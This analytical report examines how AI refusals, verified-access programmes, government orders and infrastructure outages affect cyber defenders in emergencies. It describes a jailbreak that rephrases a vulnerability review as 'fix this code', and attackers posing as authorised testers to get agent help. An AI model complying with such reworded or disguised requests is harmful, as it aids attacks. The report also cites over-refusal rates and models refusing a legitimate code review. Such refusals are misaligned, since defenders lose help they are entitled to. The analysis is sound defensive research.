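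But the companies partly agree on which subjects are dangerous. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested refused more often on sensitive subjects, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, than on others. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, this shared increase makes joint refusals more common than they would be if the models refused independently. The subjects that drew the most refusals also differed between companies, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals on chemical risks, while Claude 4 Opus refused far more on biology because of its classifiers. The test used scenarios chosen because the models disagreed about them, so the results may overstate the differences between companies.

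None of these studies used requests from a real emergency, but they suggest that two companies' models can have anywhere from almost none to most of their refusals in common, depending on the subject and which models are compared.

### Fable's switch to Opus

Claude Fable 5 has a built-in backup in Anthropic's apps, where a weaker Opus model usually takes over flagged requests. How useful this backup is to a user depends mainly on how many of Fable's refused requests Opus would also refuse.

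In some tests, a second model very rarely refuses when the first does. In Kassianik and colleagues' hacking exercises, switching to Opus 4.8 would have got past Fable 5's refusal in about 112 of 117 runs. But at Hugging Face in July 2026, Opus and Fable both refused.

These results fit together if Opus follows a looser version of Fable's rules. Fable's wide safety margin blocks many requests that Opus is allowed to answer, so switching to Opus gets those answered. Switching doesn't help with requests that Anthropic wants both models to refuse. Those may often include material from a live attack, though nobody has published enough about Hugging Face's requests to be sure.

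If Fable refuses everything that Opus refuses, the pair will refuse exactly as often as Opus alone. Suppose that Fable refuses 60 of 100 crisis requests and Opus refuses 25, all of them among the 60. After the switch to Opus, 25 requests still have no answer. Now suppose that the second model comes from another company and also refuses 25 of the 100, but that its refusals are unrelated to Fable's. It would refuse about 15 of Fable's 60, leaving about ten fewer requests unanswered than Opus does, even though the two backups have the same refusal rate.

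The second model may also have classifiers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a difficult set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A user who switches from one Anthropic model to another may meet a similar classifier.

The switch is still reasonable. Anthropic can let a weaker model answer doubtful requests because it gives an attacker less help, and most users whose questions are wrongly flagged are better off with an answer from Opus than with none. But the switch serves a different purpose from a backup in an emergency plan, which has to work on the requests that the first model's maker is most reluctant to answer.

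### Which differences matter

A team choosing a second model could look for one with a different maker, training data, refusal policy or place of operation. For refusals, the policy matters most, because it determines which requests a model should turn down. A different maker helps mainly because it usually has a different policy. This would explain why the maker had only a small effect on wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues but a very large effect on refusals in *RefusalBench*. Companies may train their models on similar text but disagree about how much biology to allow.

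The maker's name doesn't reliably predict whether two models will refuse the same prompts, though. Models from different companies can follow similar rules, as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem to for many of the *FalseReject* prompts. Models from the same company can also follow very different rules. In *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. If the two faced the same prompts, Opus 4.6 must have answered more than half of those that Opus 4.7 refused.

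Different training data probably matters more for the quality of the answers. If two models learned from the same mistaken explanation of a piece of malware, both may repeat it, and a responder who sees them agree will be too confident. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this risk grows as models improve, and that buying from a second company reduces it only slightly. Running the code in a sealed test environment is a better way to check an answer than asking another model.

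Where a model runs matters because a model on the team's own machines runs without the provider's classifiers. In the *Door-in-the-Face* test, the classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of Opus 5's wrongful refusals, so removing it could make a large difference. But customers can't download Opus 5, so to avoid the classifier they have to use an open-weight model, and those can refuse too. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open-weight model from Meta in Zhang and colleagues' test, complied with only 56% of the harmless prompts. Meta's far smaller Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78%, but few responders would trust a model that small to analyze an attacker's code.

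## Advance verification of defenders at Anthropic and OpenAI

Security teams can avoid a provider's classifiers by running an open-weight model or by joining one of the verified-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run. An attacker should find it harder to produce a company registration and a passport than to claim authority in a request. The checks take time, though, and a team under attack may not have much.

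### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026. It now has three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
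| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Hugging Face's log analysis in July 2026 would have belonged in the first tier. All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

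The tiers apply to Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. They do not cover Fable, so an approved team whose software calls Fable would have to switch to Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards. The programme would not help a laboratory working on an outbreak, because it relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves the biology safeguards in place in every tier.

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, and organisations confirm that they have certain protections. For Defense Access, this means using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replacing API keys (secret codes that let programs call the model) at least every seven days.

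Red Team Access requires more evidence. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can still apply if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let some others store the data in cloud systems they control. Retention adds to DeGrazia's concern about sending attack logs containing stolen passwords to an outside company.

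Anthropic warns that approved members may still see "some model refusals and classifier blocks for allowed security work". It doesn't say how often, so a team has to find out by testing its own requests after joining.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a more capable programming model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing software or someone planning to attack it. The company acknowledged that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

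By August OpenAI called the programme Daybreak and had divided it into two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, including those who analyse malware or respond to incidents. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the system that screens ordinary customers' security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer risky requests.

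Removing the screening system doesn't change the model's training. When OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, Daybreak Blue approval made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Kassianik and colleagues found a much larger effect on their hacking exercises. Sol solved most of them once their account had passed OpenAI's identity check. The two results are compatible if the screening system blocked most of the exercises, while the model's own training made it refuse most of OpenAI's test requests. Neither test measured whether Sol would explain an attacker's code. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts browser cookies, and Sol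 refuses even with Blue. A responder who found such a tool on an employee's laptop would ask what it did, and Sol might well answer.

OpenAI announced that Blue removes the system-level guardrails, but on its help page it tells approved customers that their requests may still be blocked, slowed or rerouted, and that the model may still refuse them.

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with little money. The programme starts in the United States and gives priority to services such as water systems, electricity grids and local governments. OpenAI wanted defenders to use the subsidised access within six months, and about 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a smaller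 offer that Anthropic made in August, a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. Free credits help a small team pay for the models, but the team still needs approval to get the relaxed safeguards.

### Approval times and the length of an attack

Anthropic publishes target times for its reviews, and OpenAI's help page gives none.

| Step | Published time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Two days |
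| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | No target |
| Anthropic, approval to serve clients | About one week |
| Anthropic, Mythos through a cloud provider | About five business days after approval |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | None |

The intruder was inside Hugging Face's production systems for at most 62 hours, from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. A two-day review would have taken up 48 of those hours even if Hugging Face had applied the moment the intruder got in.

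A victim can't apply before it knows about the attack, so a more realistic comparison starts on the Monday. With a two-day target, Hugging Face would have expected an answer on Wednesday 15 July. By Thursday it had analysed the full log with GLM-5.2. Approval might have arrived in time to help with that analysis, but not to help stop the intruder. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave a target of seven business days. On that schedule the answer would have been due on 22 July, six days after Hugging Face told the public about the attack.

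Two days is also a target for a reply, which may be a request for more information. Applicants can't edit an application after sending it, and must wait seven days to reapply if turned down. Only an owner or administrator of the organisation's account can apply, so a security team that discovers an attack on a Saturday may first have to find one.

Approval doesn't always give immediate access. Individual and Team plans get it automatically. In Anthropic's Console, the service for programs that call its models, an administrator has to choose or create a workspace, add the right people and switch the programme on. The default workspace isn't eligible, so software that uses it would need new settings. An organisation that reaches Claude through a cloud company waits about five more business days for Mythos. Amazon's Bedrock service supports the programme only for customers with a data retention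 exemption.

OpenAI has similar steps. An administrator enables Daybreak for a project, enables the particular model, and then creates a new key or refreshes the old credentials. OpenAI says the identity check may be quick, but access depends on a wider review. If the applicant fails verification, OpenAI offers no retry or appeal, and its support staff can't override the result.

A team can do all of this months before an attack, when the approval time hardly matters. The delay mainly hurts organisations that never expected to need the programme, or that learn only during an attack that their usual model refuses their requests.

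### Help during an attack

Hospitals often have an emergency override that grants access immediately and is reviewed afterwards. Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's help page describes a similar override or a faster review for applicants under attack. When a review takes longer than its target time, Anthropic tells applicants that they do not need to contact support.

OpenAI has helped some victims outside the normal process. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI says teams used this help to review code and develop patches while the water systems kept running. It doesn't say how soon after the attacks the help arrived, and utilities can't count on getting a similar offer in a future emergency.

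A second case is much less well documented. OpenCode, which makes a widely used AI programming tool, runs a Console service that stores customers' API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so a team can share the models without everyone seeing the keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached an old system on the night of 16 October 2026 and may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of Console users. Two days later, co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been trying to get in "non stop" for 48 hours.

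Posts on social media said that AI models began refusing OpenCode's requests during the attack, and that help came through Daybreak Blue. The company's formal statements don't confirm this. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) covers its public statement and its email to affected users, and reports nothing about refusals. If the posts are right, OpenAI can admit a customer to Daybreak during an attack. But OpenCode was unusually well placed to ask, because its chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users and the company was already working with OpenAI on the breach.

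An organisation without such contacts may do better to hire a firm that already has access. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of clients if they obtain a separate approval for each service. The firm's staff must operate the model, and the client sees only the finished work. Because Anthropic approves the service and not each client, a firm could already be approved when a hospital calls. OpenAI has a similar route through its partners, which offer more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak models. The hospital would still want to sign the contract in advance, since agreeing terms with a new firm during an attack could easily take a day.

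### New shared dependencies

Verified access can prevent some of the refusals that two models would otherwise share. It also adds new shared dependencies, such as an account, a login system and an approval that the provider can withdraw.

The login system may be the most important of these. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, which leaves fewer secrets to steal. A program proves its identity through the organisation's identity provider, the system that issues its digital credentials, and receives short-lived access to Claude. But responders sometimes have to shut down an identity provider that an attacker has entered, and doing so could cut off Claude along with email, file servers and any second AI service that relies on the same provider.

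Until December, Defense Access allows keys that last up to seven days, so a team that keeps one for emergencies must keep renewing it. If a team makes a seven-day key only for a practice exercise every 13 weeks, it has a working key on 7 of every 91 days, or about an 8% chance of having one when an attack begins on a random day. Automatic renewal solves this as long as the renewal system keeps working during the attack. Staggering the renewals also helps, for the same reason that nuclear plants stagger their tests. If two workspaces renew their keys on different days, a fault in the renewal process will show up in one while the other still has a working key.

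The seat limits on the two higher tiers can cause a more sudden failure. In the Console, if an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic suspends the programme in every workspace until the number comes back down. Every administrator of the organisation takes up a seat, including those who never use the models for security work. Suppose a company with Red Team Access has filled 74 of its 75 seats. During an attack, it makes two more people administrators to help with accounts and billing. That brings the total to 76, and all of its red team members lose access. Removing one person fixes the problem, but someone first has to work out that Claude started refusing to discuss exploits because the company added administrators.

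Defense Access has no default seat limit, so most incident responders wouldn't have this problem. They could still lose access through a provider's mistake. In August 2026, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from an unspecified number of individual accounts after correcting what it called a "technical issue" in its verification process. It apologised for the error and asked the affected users to reapply under its current rules, but didn't guarantee that it would readmit them.

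The request to reapply suggests that the faulty process had approved people without checking them properly. If so, OpenAI had a good reason to act quickly, because some of them might have been impostors. But the removal shows how verification can become a coupling factor. The affected users all lost access for the same reason, even though they may have had different employers, computers and internet connections. Two volunteers who maintain an open-source project might each get approval so that one can work if the other is locked out, but a fault in the process that approved them could lock out both.

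Approved security firms create the same dependency on a larger scale. If a firm uses Claude to serve 50 hospitals and Anthropic withdraws its approval, all 50 lose that help at once. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Stolen credentials are a particular problem because revoking them, which is the correct response, also interrupts the defence. OpenCode told affected users to revoke and replace their keys, and they then had to update every program that used the old ones. A company that used those keys in its security tools would have had to switch the tools off during an incident. Poireault relays advice from the security firm Safeguard to create new keys before revoking the old ones, which shortens the interruption but leaves the thief with a working key for longer.

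### Impostors and stolen accounts

A more lenient programme would spare defenders some of this trouble, but it would also be easier for attackers to join. Attackers already pose as defenders. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes how OpenAnalysis recovered records of more than 1,000 AI agent sessions from a server an attacker had used. The attacker's requests to Claude and OpenAI's Codex looked like authorised security testing, but the targets were real victims.

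Helton compares Anthropic's identity checks to the rules requiring banks to identify their customers. American law can hold a bank responsible for what criminals do with its accounts, and deliberately not looking is no defence. Helton thinks AI companies may face similar questions about liability, so offensive security research shouldn't come from anonymous accounts.

The comparison also shows the limits of identity checks. Criminals open bank accounts with false papers or pay other people to open them, so banks keep monitoring accounts after approving them. Anthropic retains data for the same purpose. An identity check can establish who is asking, but a real security professional may have bad intentions, or someone else may be using the professional's account.

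Thieves have targeted AI accounts. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took weeks to notice that its keys had been stolen. METR, which works with models before their release, believed that the hackers behind a separate attack in May wanted money and might have been looking for access to advanced models. An account with relaxed refusals would presumably be worth even more to thieves.

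Short-lived keys would limit the damage from this kind of theft. If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, the key will work for another three and a half days on average. But expiry helps little if the thief can return and copy the next key.

OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key by 1 September 2026, and Anthropic will require a phishing-resistant login method for Defense Access from 15 December. Both requirements make a stolen password much less useful. But eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) describes malware that steals a session after the user has logged in. The thief then needs no password, so a security key that protects only the login may not help.

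No set of checks will keep every impostor and thief out of a large programme. If 5,000 people have verified access and thieves take over one in 500 accounts each year, ten attackers a year would get relaxed safeguards. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the tier allows. The attackers could probably get explanations of malware from an open-weight model anyway, but with working exploits they might do serious damage. It therefore makes sense to require light checks for defensive work and strict ones for offensive tools, which is roughly how Anthropic's tiers work.

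### Small teams and applicants in other countries

The developers of OpenWorker, an open-source tool for running AI agents, wanted to check their own code for security problems. *Open Models Open Harnesses Open Security* reports that Claude Code, running Fable 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, refused to complete the review. Codex mapped the possible attacks reasonably well before it stopped. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. They complained that refusing could not improve security when the alternative was an attacker finding the flaws first.

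The team has reason to complain, but a provider can't easily tell whether code belongs to the person who submits it, because anyone can download an open-source project and ask for its weaknesses. Anthropic has since moved towards the team's position by letting ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1. Open-source maintainers can also apply for Defense Access as individuals, but they need a paid plan, must show identity documents and usually have to accept data retention. The team could instead do the job the same afternoon with a downloaded model.

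Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers, and neither can organisations on Anthropic's Team plan, which makes these tiers harder for small teams to reach. An independent researcher who needs to go beyond malware analysis and reproduce an attacker's exploit may have no way to qualify without joining or founding an organisation.

Applicants outside the United States can face obstacles that better paperwork won't remove. Anthropic said in its earlier October page that it considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the technology, and the risk that "access could be compelled". It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It named no countries. Anthropic might turn down a hospital it has no doubts about if the government there can force companies to hand over their accounts.

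OpenAI's subsidies began in the United States, and in September the company said it intended to extend them to partner countries within weeks. OpenAI may have started in the United States partly because it has contacts there, but water utilities elsewhere still have less help against the same attackers.

If both companies distrust the same government, an applicant's location becomes a coupling factor, so applying to the second company won't make up for a refusal by the first. A hospital in that position could still prepare an open-weight model in advance.

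## Two events that cut off many AI users at once

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone, including security teams it had already vetted. In November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, interrupted ChatGPT and Claude on the same day. No classifier or model had judged a user's request dangerous in either case, so rewording the request would not have helped.

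### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest security tools. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic.

According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

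The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's staff, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that evening, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 pm, a clear case of failing closed.

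Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days, until 1 July. That is about seven times as long as the intruder spent in Hugging Face's production systems the following month.

### The bypass and the response from defenders

Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organisations handle reports of vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues", but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

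Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could look for weaknesses by asking a model to fix code, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. In one case Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need a model that finds flaws, repairs them and tests the repairs. She was partly right. The classifier Anthropic trained in response blocks the technique, but it also causes more wrongful refusals, the kind of drawback she had predicted.

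Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*), and the total soon reached nearly 150 (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). The signatories included security staff from Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are better evidence of how much defenders wanted the models than of how dangerous the bypass was.

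The letter argues both that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws and that the order took the best models away from defenders. These claims are in tension, because if other models were just as good, defenders lost little. Stamos's comments to Axios suggest a way to reconcile them. He said that many models could find flaws like those in Amazon's test, but only the Mythos models could turn such findings into complete automated attacks. On that view, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, while the order also removed Mythos 5, which was harder to replace.

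### The government's reasons

The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. In his view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning. Both sides agree that Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

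Officials may also have been worried about China. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. According to the same report, Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding to Glasswing a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

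A concern about foreign access would explain the order's ban on foreign nationals better than the bypass does. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, so the ban would not have solved that problem. But export controls may simply have been the quickest legal tool available. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that even the legal basis for export controls was very shaky.

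### Who kept access

The order did not mention Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had given to Glasswing members in April. The security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept using it, according to National Technology News's *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join Glasswing but learned on the day of the order that it would not get access, according to Outlook Business. The NSA was using the newest version of Mythos and lost access to it, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

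On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. Foreign defenders had to wait longer, regardless of any checks they had already passed.

The immediate harm was probably modest. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so few teams could have built an emergency plan around it. Fable already refused so much security work that the open letter called its protections a "source of humor". Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. But the same order could have covered a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

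The models' ability to find flaws in software made them useful to defenders and also alarmed the government. If a wave of AI-assisted attacks began, defenders would want such models more, and officials would have more reason to restrict them. One order is too little evidence to show how often this would happen.

Buying Fable through several cloud companies would not have helped, because Anthropic had to withdraw the model itself. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Buying from a second AI company would have helped only partly. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners approved by the US government. For a few days, the US government was restricting the newest models from both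 companies. Their older models remained available, so a team that had tested one of those still had a fallback.

If a provider checked users' nationality in advance, it could obey a similar order without cutting off American citizens. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. But many security teams include foreign nationals. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that broad restrictions could split teams and slow their repairs.

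### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Many companies put Cloudflare's network between their servers and the public. The network speeds up their websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots (automated visitors). To spot bots, it uses a machine-learning model that scores each request based on features listed in a file.

In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes to respond quickly to new bots. The larger file exceeded a size limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed.

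Serious failures began at 11:20. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06, so the worst of the outage lasted a little over three hours and the whole outage almost six. Cloudflare does not say what percentage of its traffic it lost, but says this was its first outage since 2019 to stop most of its core traffic.

Sites on an older version of the routing software stayed up, but the system gave all their visitors a bot score of zero. Those that used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. Like wrongful refusals, these were false positives, and they all came from one bad file.

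Customers normally change their bot rules through Cloudflare's online dashboard. But the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Most customers could not log in, although anyone with a session already open could still work. Access improved at 13:10, then worsened from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the system.

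Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Good and bad versions of the file alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down at the same time, but that failure turned out to be unrelated.

Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) reports that both ChatGPT and Claude had trouble. In its incident log, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), Anthropic attributed about three hours of errors to an unnamed outside vendor and listed only the claude.ai website as affected. A responder who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in a browser could therefore have hit the same fault twice, while a program calling Claude directly may have kept working.

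The failure also looked different from an ordinary loss of connection. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks, found that Cloudflare's servers were reachable but returned errors. A team that tested only its internet connection would have found nothing wrong.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

The second outage was shorter and began with an emergency. That week, researchers had disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. To protect customers while they repaired their sites, Cloudflare's engineers began raising the amount of each request that its filter could inspect from the first 128 kilobytes to the first megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

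They introduced that change gradually. But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger limit, so they switched it off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, sites that used both the older routing software and a standard set of Cloudflare's security rules returned errors. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves.

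The newer routing software did not have the bug because it was written in a different programming language, which prevents this type of error. In November, however, both versions had mishandled the same oversized file. Having two different versions protected against a coding mistake but not against bad data that both had to read.

Claude was probably affected again. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) records an outage that Anthropic began investigating at 09:02 and an "upstream provider" had fixed by 09:18. Anthropic did not name the provider, but the times match Cloudflare's. The evidence that ChatGPT and Claude failed together comes from November.

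The December outage is the more worrying one for emergency planning, even though it lasted only 25 minutes. Suppose that a three-hour outage happens once a year at a random time. The chance that it overlaps with a particular 62-hour attack is about

(62 + 3) / 8,760 = 0.7%.

This estimate assumes that outages and attacks are unrelated. But the React flaw gave security teams urgent work and led one of their suppliers to make the changes that caused an outage. When a new flaw leads to an outage in this way, the outage is more likely to come when people need help.

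Cloudflare had promised safeguards after November but had not finished them by 5 December. It planned to introduce configuration changes gradually and check their effects. It also planned to make more of its systems fail open, so that if a file was corrupt, they would use an earlier version or let traffic through without a score. Letting traffic through unscored keeps websites running but lets more bots in until someone repairs the file.

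### Mapping shared dependencies

Two AI suppliers may share a network provider, a regulator, a customer's login system or a cloud company. A 15-hour outage at Amazon's data centres in October 2025 stopped people from using services as different as Zoom and the game platform Roblox, according to beSpacific's *Massive Cloudflare outage is affecting X, ChatGPT, and even Downdetector* (2025). Snyk's *When a Government Pulls an AI Model* (2026) recommends that companies list every AI service they depend on and plan for losing each one. Snyk sells security software, including tools for making such lists, but the advice doesn't require buying anything.

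A list of services is not enough because it doesn't show what they have in common. Suppose a hospital in Belgium has three AI tools for investigating an attack, and its staff write down what each one depends on.

| Tool | Network provider | Login | Government that could withdraw it | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in a browser | Cloudflare | Hospital account | United States | Anthropic's cloud suppliers |
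| ChatGPT in a browser | Cloudflare | Hospital account | United States | OpenAI's cloud suppliers |
| Downloaded open-weight model | None | Hospital account | Belgium | Hospital server |

The staff then cross out one entry at a time and see what still works. If Cloudflare fails or the United States issues an export order, the hospital loses the first two tools but keeps the downloaded model. If its login system fails, the hospital loses all three, even though three different organisations made the models. The hospital can fix this cheaply by creating a separate account on the server and keeping the password in a safe.

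Next, the staff cross out everything a single emergency could remove. In a ransomware attack, the intruder might encrypt the server while hospital staff shut down the login system to contain the damage. The hospital would again lose all three tools, and the password in the safe would be useless. A copy of the model on a powerful laptop kept off the hospital network would survive both.

Each row of the table should describe one way of reaching a model, because a company's website and its API can have different dependencies. Public reports don't always identify these dependencies. Anthropic's incident reports, for example, mention a "third-party vendor" and an "upstream provider" without naming them. To fill in the table, a team can check the outage histories of two services for hours when both failed. It can also ask each supplier which network and cloud companies it uses, though the answer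 may leave out those companies' own suppliers.

A practice session will find some of the problems the table misses. The team can spend an afternoon blocking its normal login system on a few test machines and trying to open each tool. Cloudflare's customers might have discovered the problem with Turnstile this way if Cloudflare had let them simulate a failure. The session should also include a few realistic requests, because the table doesn't show whether two models would refuse the same ones.

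Companies can also learn what they depend on from real outages. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies to ask themselves, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened new accounts with other suppliers. The answers show which tools people needed but could not reach, and which workarounds are still in place. Those workarounds matter because an account opened in a hurry may have weaker protection than the one it replaced.

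## Automated content moderation in the pandemic of 2020 and the war of October 2023

Nobody has published figures comparing an AI service's refusal rates before and during a real emergency, but social media companies have released similar figures for their moderation filters, which remove or hide posts that seem to break the rules. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, YouTube and Facebook sent home many of the people who corrected their filters' mistakes. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and war began in Gaza, Facebook's owner Meta deliberately made its filters stricter.

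### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses a classifier to flag suspicious videos, which people then review. Each quarter these reviewers clear millions of the flagged videos, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Their decisions also help train the classifier.

In March 2020 YouTube closed review offices, and Facebook sent home all its contract reviewers. Michigan Public (2020) reported that some of the work has to be done in an office for privacy and security reasons, and this requirement was the coupling factor. YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers, enough to cover for anyone who fell ill or resigned, but closing the offices affected large numbers of them at once.

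YouTube chose to let its classifier remove many videos that no person had seen. It could have limited the classifier's removals to the number of videos the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept removals accurate but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The table uses figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020).

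| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

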